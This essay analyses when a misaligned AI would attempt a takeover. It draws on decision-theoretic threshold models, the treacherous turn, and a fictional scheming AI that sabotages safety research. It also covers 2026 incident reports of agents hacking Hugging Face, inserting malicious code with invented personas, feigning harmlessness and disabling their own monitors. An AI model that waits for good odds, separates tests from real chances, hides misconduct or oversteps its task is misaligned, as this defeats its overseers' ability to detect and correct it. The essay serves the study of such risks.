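The human rate of 50% doesn't predict how often this AI would succeed or how often it would try. As with the general, the AI's caution keeps its success rate nearly the same in every row. The danger depends on how often odds above 90% arise, which differs by a factor of 100 million between the top and bottom rows.

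An AI's latent odds may also not fit any of these distributions. They depend on what the system can do and on the defences around it, and both can change within months. A forecaster would learn more from studying these capabilities and defences than from refining the success rate of coups.

### What sets the AI's threshold

An AI that wants little more than it already has would gain little by taking over. Suppose success would be a tenth as good as failure would be bad (B = 0.1 and C = 1), and waiting is neither good nor bad (W = 0). The threshold rule, t = (C + W)/(B + C), then gives 91%. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it, and replacement would be 90% as bad as a failed attempt (W = −0.9), the threshold falls to 9% despite its modest goals.

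*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to show how expected shutdown affects an AI's choice between cooperating and seizing control. The AI earns one unit of reward at every step until humans shut it down, and it values each later step 1% less than the one before. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Seizing control ends that risk and is worth 99 units, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. The AI therefore attacks if it would lose less than about 49 units.

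Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, but whether it will succeed is what a plotter cares about most. The chance of success is easy to add. If a failed attack leads to nothing worse than shutdown, the AI should attack when its chance of success is greater than the value of cooperating divided by 99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | never attacks |
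| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

The AI's patience matters as much as the risk of shutdown. If it values each later step 10% less than the one before, attacking is worth 9 units even when victory is certain, while cooperating at a 1% risk of shutdown is worth 9.2, so the AI would not attack.

In this model an AI attacks immediately or never because its odds don't change, but real odds might. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance in a year, when it will be more capable or its developers will be running many more copies of it. If replacement would be as bad as a failed attempt, and success as good as failure is bad, the AI should maximise its overall chance of winning. It should therefore wait if the risk of being replaced during the year is below one third, because at one third, waiting also gives it a 60% chance (two thirds of 90%).

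Defences that improve over time have the opposite effect. If the AI expects its chance of success to fall to 50% next year, it should act now even if nobody plans to replace it. A security upgrade that developers announce long in advance could therefore bring an attempt forward, while one already in place only makes success less likely.

Developers might also raise the threshold by giving the AI something to lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AI systems to cooperate and training them to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. In Forethought's main example, the AI's utility from w dollars is

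u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The first $100 gives this AI 63% of its maximum utility, and $394 gives it 98%. If it estimates a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans will pay as promised, about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate.

With a somewhat larger payment, the odds of winning this AI needs before it rebels are almost exactly equal to its confidence that humans will pay. If it is 90% confident, it will rebel only if its odds are better than 90%. Forethought accepts that payments won't restrain an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. The scheme also depends on training, because an AI that didn't end up with the goals its developers wanted might not have the attitude to risk they wanted either. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broader target and easier to reward accurately, and that even a rough approximation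 would do. For example, an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would still settle for about $1,000 a day.

Training may also make an AI averse to the steps a takeover requires, such as lying or killing. Such an aversion raises the AI's threshold, whereas Henning von Tresckow's was lowered because he valued having tried to overthrow Hitler whatever the outcome. For the AI that expects replacement, an aversion worth 0.5 would raise the threshold from 9% to 55%.

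### Cooperating until it can win

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes what he calls the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Its developers see it behave well in a closed test environment and conclude that smarter systems are safer. Once the AI is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

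The table of latent odds shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose an AI with a threshold of 90% moves from the bottom row to the top row as it becomes more capable. Its success rate would rise only from 91% to 95%, but it would go from taking one opportunity in a billion to taking one in ten. Its developers would see no attempts for a long time, and the first one would probably succeed.

A record without attacks is more reassuring if the AI had good opportunities to attack. Suppose observers begin with a 10% suspicion that a system would attack if its chance of winning were at least 90%, and otherwise believe it would never attack. They then see 1,000 opportunities pass without an attempt. If good odds were common (k = 1), their suspicion should fall almost to zero. If good odds were rarer, it should fall only to 9% (k = 4) or stay at 10% (k = 9). Years of good behaviour by a system that never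 had a good chance of winning are therefore almost no evidence of how it would behave if it had one.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without a long deception beforehand. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Because its earlier cooperation was sincere, even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception during those years.

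Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a less dramatic case, a fictional AI called CoCo-Q that would like to take over but knows it has no realistic chance. It does most of its work as asked and sometimes quietly sabotages safety research. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none gives it a plan worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers replace it before it attempts anything, and its more capable successor takes over.

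CoCo-Q doesn't gamble, even though it will soon be obsolete. When the odds are low, an AI needs only a little to lose for holding back to make sense. If success is as good as failure is bad, an AI with a 1% chance of success will hold back unless waiting is at least 98% as bad as failing. For CoCo-Q, the hope that its sabotage might help a successor with similar goals could be enough. Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept termination calmly if it expected its successor to share its goals. The hope may be faint, though, since Redwood Research thinks two misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers didn't intend, would often have different goals from each other.

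The stakes can reverse this conclusion. If success would be 100 times as good as failure would be bad, a 1% chance is just worth taking, even for an AI that risks nothing by waiting. So the prediction that weak AIs will stay quiet assumes that their ambitions are limited or their odds are well below 1%.

### Early attempts at poor odds

The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) makes the opposite prediction, that some AIs will attack too soon. It argues that the most overconfident AI will act first. In its simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. Their estimates average ten years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of two years, but the first attack usually comes after about four.

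Competition between coup plotters has the same effect on a smaller scale. The effect weakens with fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often comes after about seven and a half years. With three, there is a one in eight chance that nobody attacks early, because each AI is equally likely to guess too high or too low.

titotal also tries a version in which developers release AIs over five years, with later models needing less preparation and judging it better. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. The weaker models get a head start, and the better ones arrive too late to stop them from ruining the surprise.

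The simulations treat each AI as an independent forecaster. A thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so they may behave more like a single plotter than a thousand. The simulated AIs also never revise their estimates or allow for their own optimism. titotal expects that some AIs would insist on near-certainty before acting but sees no reason all of them would, especially when a weak AI knows that a better one will soon replace it.

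Even a careful AI could make many mistaken attempts if good opportunities are rare. Suppose it gets 10,000 opportunities with a true 40% chance of success and 100 with a true 95% chance. It recognises all the good ones but mistakes one in a hundred of the poor ones for good. It makes 200 attempts, half of them by mistake, and succeeds in only about 68% of them, despite a threshold of 90%. The success rates in the first table therefore hold only for an AI that almost never misjudges a poor opportunity.

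*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to expect clumsy or partial takeover attempts. A model may expect training to change its values before it could win, which gives it a reason not to wait. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model that excels at hacking might overrate its ability to do everything else a takeover requires. The first reason lowers the minimum odds of success a model would accept, while the second leads it to act when its real odds are below that minimum. Both kinds of attempt would look alike to an observer, as those of desperate and overconfident captains do in the record of coups.

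A failed attempt would help people only if they recognised it. titotal imagines early attempts so inept that people dismiss them as bad malware, and worries that such failures could create a false sense of security. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "Maybe" and says that people must prepare now if they want to make use of any warning shots. It points out that NASA's engineers knew enough about rockets to work out exactly what had gone wrong in the fatal Apollo 1 fire.

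### Attempts that may never come

Some doubt that even a misaligned AI would want to take over. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) summarises an argument by Sharadin (2024), who holds that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. More power may be better than less for nearly any goal, but it doesn't follow that seizing extreme power is better than the AI's alternatives. *Misalignment or misuse?* still takes the risk of takeover seriously.

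Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point from the other side of the debate in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Classic arguments for AI risk, Carlsmith writes, rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily. For example, Bostrom's AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made one. Rechecking is worth almost nothing to the AI, but that is enough reason to take over if success is certain and trying has no downside.

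If B is 0.001 and C is 1, the threshold for attempting a takeover is a 99.9% chance of success, so a 1% chance of failure is enough to deter the paperclip-checker. An AI with a short horizon may have no reason to try even if success is certain. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes, which gains nothing from a takeover that would need a week.

If thresholds are high and defences are strong, there may never be an attempt. At k = 9 and a threshold of 90%, the chance of even one attempt in a million opportunities would be only one in a thousand. The sceptics' conclusion is most likely to hold for AIs with limited goals, weak abilities and no reason to fear replacement. Carlsmith thinks these earlier, weaker systems matter a great deal because people may need their help to make later ones safe.

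A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that if conflicting values led powerful agents to violence, history would contain far more violent takeovers, because most people don't share one another's values. This is partly a selection error. Most people have never had a realistic chance of taking over anything, so their restraint reveals little about what they would do with one. Captives on slave ships had every reason to revolt, yet most voyages have no recorded revolt. The argument works better for people who could have seized power and didn't, such as generals in stable democracies, but they had salaries, pensions and a shared respect for the law. An AI might have none of these unless somebody provides them.

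### Conquistadors and other reference classes

A forecaster with no record of AI takeovers to study can look for a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one in some important way. Human coups are one such class. Others are inventions that people feared would end the world and species that met a more capable newcomer.

The answer depends heavily on which cases are included. One common statistical rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n cases as 0.5/(n + 1). If 20 past inventions seemed dangerous enough to threaten humanity, the estimated chance that the next one destroys it is 2.4%. If 80 did, it is 0.6%. The list also has a selection effect that archival research can't correct, because if any of those inventions had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count it.

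Extinction rates raise the same difficulty. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, but the share among all species is far smaller. A forecaster could defend applying either figure to humans meeting a more capable AI. Averaging the rates for inventions, species and coups would also produce a number with no clear meaning, because the first is a chance per invention, the second per species and the third per attempt.

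Some writers on AI risk prefer to argue from individual conquests. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas with fewer. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had far fewer resources than the states they attacked. On this argument, an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take power.

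Using these three men as examples leaves out the conquistadors who failed. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received while trying to settle Florida in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez landed there in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men he led inland are known to have survived. A success rate for conquistadors would need to include these expeditions in the denominator, along with the ones that sponsors refused to fund.

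Defenders of the comparison reply that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. That is a good reply to the suggestion that the conquistadors were merely lucky, but it doesn't give a success rate. A single success is enough to prove that a small force can win, so the cases are much better evidence of that than of how often it happens.

Conquests such as those of Cortés and Albuquerque need care even as proof of what is possible. Smallpox struck the Aztecs during the war, and tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Cortés. Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, but he captured ports rather than empires. The role of allies may be the most useful part of the comparison, because an AI could also win by offering some people help against others.

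Cortés is also a poor model of a patient plotter. He had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, so returning empty-handed could have meant prison. In the threshold rule's terms, his value of waiting was negative, so we can infer little from his victory about his odds when he set out.

### Retraining as a purge

A ruler who suspects an officer can dismiss him before he acts. Similarly, developers who see a dangerous disposition in an AI can retrain it, which may remove the danger before the AI makes an attempt that could be recorded. But retraining may mainly remove the dispositions that developers can see.

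Suppose 100 AI models would seize power if they could. Sixty are impatient and misbehave even when their odds are poor, while the other 40 wait for better odds. In testing, developers catch 54 of the impatient models and 4 of the patient ones, and retrain them.

| | Impatient models | Patient models | All dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| If retraining always works | 6 | 36 | 42 |
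| If half the retrained models only learn to wait | 6 | 65 | 71 |

If retraining works, the number of dangerous models falls by more than half, although most of those left are patient. If it often only teaches models to hide, the number of patient models rises. Developers who count open misbehaviour would see the same improvement in both cases, because six impatient models remain either way. They would need other evidence, such as a way to inspect a model's goals directly, to know which had happened.

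Retraining, like a purge, can also provoke the attempt it was meant to prevent. If an AI has a 1% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance later, the rule in Sudduth's model of purges implies that developers could cut the later chance to 1% before the AI would gain by acting now. If its present chance were already 30%, they could cut the later one only to 30%. Retraining is therefore safest early, while the system is weak.

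Saklakov's model has a similar trap. If humans know that an AI would lose nothing by attacking, they have reason to shut it down first, and the higher risk of shutdown gives the AI still more reason to attack. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible between them. The model assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but real developers and AIs know them less well. Developers also have an advantage over a president who fears a coup, because an AI may have no chance to react between learning that it will be retrained and being retrained.

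### Where the comparison with plotters fails

A colonel planning a coup risks arrest whenever he sounds out a colleague. Copies of the same AI might not need to sound one another out, since each could expect the others to reason as it does. Whether they would act together depends on what they want. Forethought distinguishes copies that care equally about resources going to any of them from copies that care only about their own. Thousands of copies that care equally could act as a single plotter, while copies that care only about their own resources would face the same problem of trust as human officers.

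It is also less clear what counts as an attempt by an AI. Carlsmith notes that human rebellions tend to be all-or-nothing, whereas an AI might seek a little more freedom, computing power or protection from shutdown. Redwood Research's list of options for a weak AI includes writing insecure software and deliberately doing poor safety research. None of these actions would meet Powell and Thyne's requirement of an overt move against the executive, but they could improve the odds of a later attempt.

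Success would also mean something different for an AI. A coup counts as a success if its leaders hold power for seven days, and they take over a state whose clerks, tax collectors and power stations mostly keep working. An AI would have to keep control for much longer, against people who might refuse to work for it. Undecided officers often join the side they expect to win, but nobody knows whether they would join an AI for the same reason.

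Developers can test an AI by staging an opportunity to take over, which no president can safely do with his generals. Forethought expects AIs to realise that an apparent opportunity may be a test. If an AI can't tell tests from real opportunities and one in ten is a test, an apparent 95% chance of success is really about 86%, which is too low for an AI that requires 90%. An AI that can tell the difference would behave well in every test and still take the real opportunity.

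## Do present AI systems wait for good odds?

Nobody has reported an AI system trying to seize power. In 2026, developers and testers disclosed dozens of cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took unauthorised actions such as breaking into other organisations' computers. The agents were trying to finish assigned tasks, so these cases are not failed coups and we can't infer the odds of a takeover from how they ended. But we can use them to study whether agents weigh their odds before breaking a rule and whether they count getting caught as a drawback.

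### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to capture a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

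Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

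Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. Many held back from using them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

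OpenAI's scorer did not actually read transcripts, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting its flag. They turned down an almost certain success because they had badly underestimated its odds, then spent days preparing to defeat a nonexistent check.

Some agents weighed their odds explicitly. One considered an experiment on the scorer that might have helped it pass. It estimated a less than 5% chance of any benefit and perhaps a more than 20% risk of ruining its task, and dropped the idea. Others ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, because the results might help the other agents. Many of those who did this believed they had already disqualified themselves. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was therefore rational.

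An agent with an impossible task will fail if it does nothing. The threshold rule also implies that it should cheat at any odds if a failed attempt would leave it no worse off. We therefore can't tell from reckless behaviour on an impossible task whether the agent ignored its odds or considered them and found it had nothing to lose.

The agents also responded to signs that the attack was working. The share of agents on the message board who took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Undecided officers similarly join a coup once it seems to be winning. But many agents joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them.

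Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents worried about humans noticing, though the agents often thought about automated checks that blocked their next step. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and a few limited what they did. One gave a typical reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This gap is strange for a plotter, who has most to fear from the people who might stop or punish him, but less so for an agent trying only to get a passing score, because what people discover a week later may not matter to it. The investigators may also have missed some cases. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and models don't write down everything that influences them.

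### The British tests

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar incident in its own research. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

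| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and press the project's maintainer to approve it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused twice and that the run ended at its time limit.

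AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which would again leave it with nothing to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took such actions when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Mythos 5 did react to the risk of discovery. When somebody challenged its code in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. But AISI describes it as persistent, not as waiting for a good moment to act, and it kept trying after a refusal. The Turkish officers who attempted the 2016 coup also went ahead after their plan had leaked, but they faced arrest if they stopped, whereas Mythos 5 would only have failed its task.

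Anthropic later replayed the incident from various points to see what would change the model's behaviour. From one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes beforehand, cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

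These replays tested whether the model responded to possible harm, not to its odds. To test the threshold rule, researchers would have to vary the model's apparent chance of succeeding or getting caught and see whether it held back.

### Behaviour under observation

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run. A single run can't establish a general trend, and a model may notice a test without behaving differently. But if noticing does change its behaviour, tests give a selected sample of that behaviour.

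The next table compares two hypothetical models that each recognise 80% of tests and mistake 10% of real situations for tests. One takes harmful actions only when it thinks the situation is real, and the other only when it thinks it is in a test. Each does so in 30% of those cases.

| When the model takes harmful actions | Rate in tests | Rate in real situations |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it thinks the situation is real | 6% | 27% |
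| Only when it thinks it is in a test | 24% | 3% |

The first model resembles a careful plotter, and it looks much safer in tests than it is. If it learned to recognise 95% of tests, its rate in tests would fall to 1.5%, while its rate in real situations would stay the same. Its developers could easily mistake this drop for the effect of better training. The second model looks more dangerous in tests than it is.

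Anthropic's results show why it is hard to tell which kind of model one has. In a September assessment of four earlier incidents, Anthropic simulated one of them. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in reality, like the second model in the table, but part of their improvement over Mythos 5 might come from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains why newer models behave better.

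A model can also call a real situation a test. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation while uploading a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge the situation real. If the second model in the table mistook 90% of real situations for tests, its rate of harmful actions in those situations would rise from 3% to 27%.

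In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is only weak evidence that the model would wait to act until nobody was watching, because it concerns what the model said afterwards, not when it chose to act.

### Can models predict their own success?

An AI can apply a threshold reliably only if it can estimate its chance of success. Human plotters often misjudge theirs, and present models do too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. If those agents had required a 75% chance of success before starting, they would still have attempted many tasks they were likely to fail.

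Some models make smaller errors. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and frontier models on tasks that they had to do by typing commands into a computer. All were overconfident. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, the worst, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

An agent that is consistently overconfident can still plan carefully. If it overestimated every chance by 15 percentage points and waited for an estimated 90% chance, it would act at a true chance of 75%, and it could correct for the error if it knew its size. It would have more trouble if it couldn't tell good opportunities from bad ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this ability on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance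 at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Models' estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling agents to look for bugs in the work they were assessing. Models may be able to judge their chances better than they do when first asked.

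All of this evidence comes from tasks that researchers can set and grade by the hundred. An AI considering a takeover would have no comparable record of past attempts to help it judge how far to trust its estimate of its odds of success.

### Incidents that somebody found and disclosed

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. METR adds incidents as it finds them, and nobody knows how many there were in total, so we can't conclude that agents deceive people in more than half of such cases.

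Developers often learn of incidents late. According to Forlini in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure page lists 19 incidents, most of them from May or June 2026, which the company discovered or disclosed only months later. Anthropic began a large review of its past tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth from January. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

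Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate measures the chance that a model will attack when it has a difficult task and an open internet connection, because most of the transcripts probably offered no such opportunity. AISI's 9 in 43 comes closer because it also counts the runs without incidents, but it applies to only one model and one challenge.

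Disclosure also filters which incidents become public. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it was time to define standards for when and how to share such incidents. Outsiders also find some cases. The research lab Transluce reported apparently failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website, although it could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that companies are examining tens of thousands of episodes.

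Even a complete list of disclosed incidents would not give a success rate. A successful coup is hard to miss, so the record of coups is mainly missing failed attempts and plots. But if an AI acts secretly, its successes may be the cases that nobody notices. Of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, one of the monitors it tested caught two but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most. In October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened monitoring during coding jobs, and NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* quotes OpenAI as having no "satisfying explanation".

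It is not even clear what counts as a success. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into its systems but did not find the information about the scorer that they were looking for.

### How careful are they, and will it last?

Like careful plotters, the agents in these incidents weighed the risk of failing their task, delayed a move they expected to fail, and prepared for days to improve its chances. But they seldom considered what people would do if they found out, and they often acted without a clear plan. Mythos 5 also carried on after refusals that should have lowered its estimate of success.

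Incident records over-represent systems that act carelessly, because a system still waiting for good odds would have caused no incident. These records can therefore show that some present systems act carelessly, but not that none of them is waiting.

Later systems may also be more careful. If they judge their own chances better, they will make fewer attempts that are bound to fail. They will also have more reason to care whether people shut them down afterwards if they have goals that outlast a single task. Training could make them more careful too. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. A system trained this way could learn that cheating is penalized only when people notice it.

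OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation of this kind and says it has improved its grading. That should help, unless the graders catch only the clumsiest misconduct. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It is more likely to be the last if AI systems learn to hide misconduct before they learn to judge their odds. If they remain overconfident, people should have more failures to notice.
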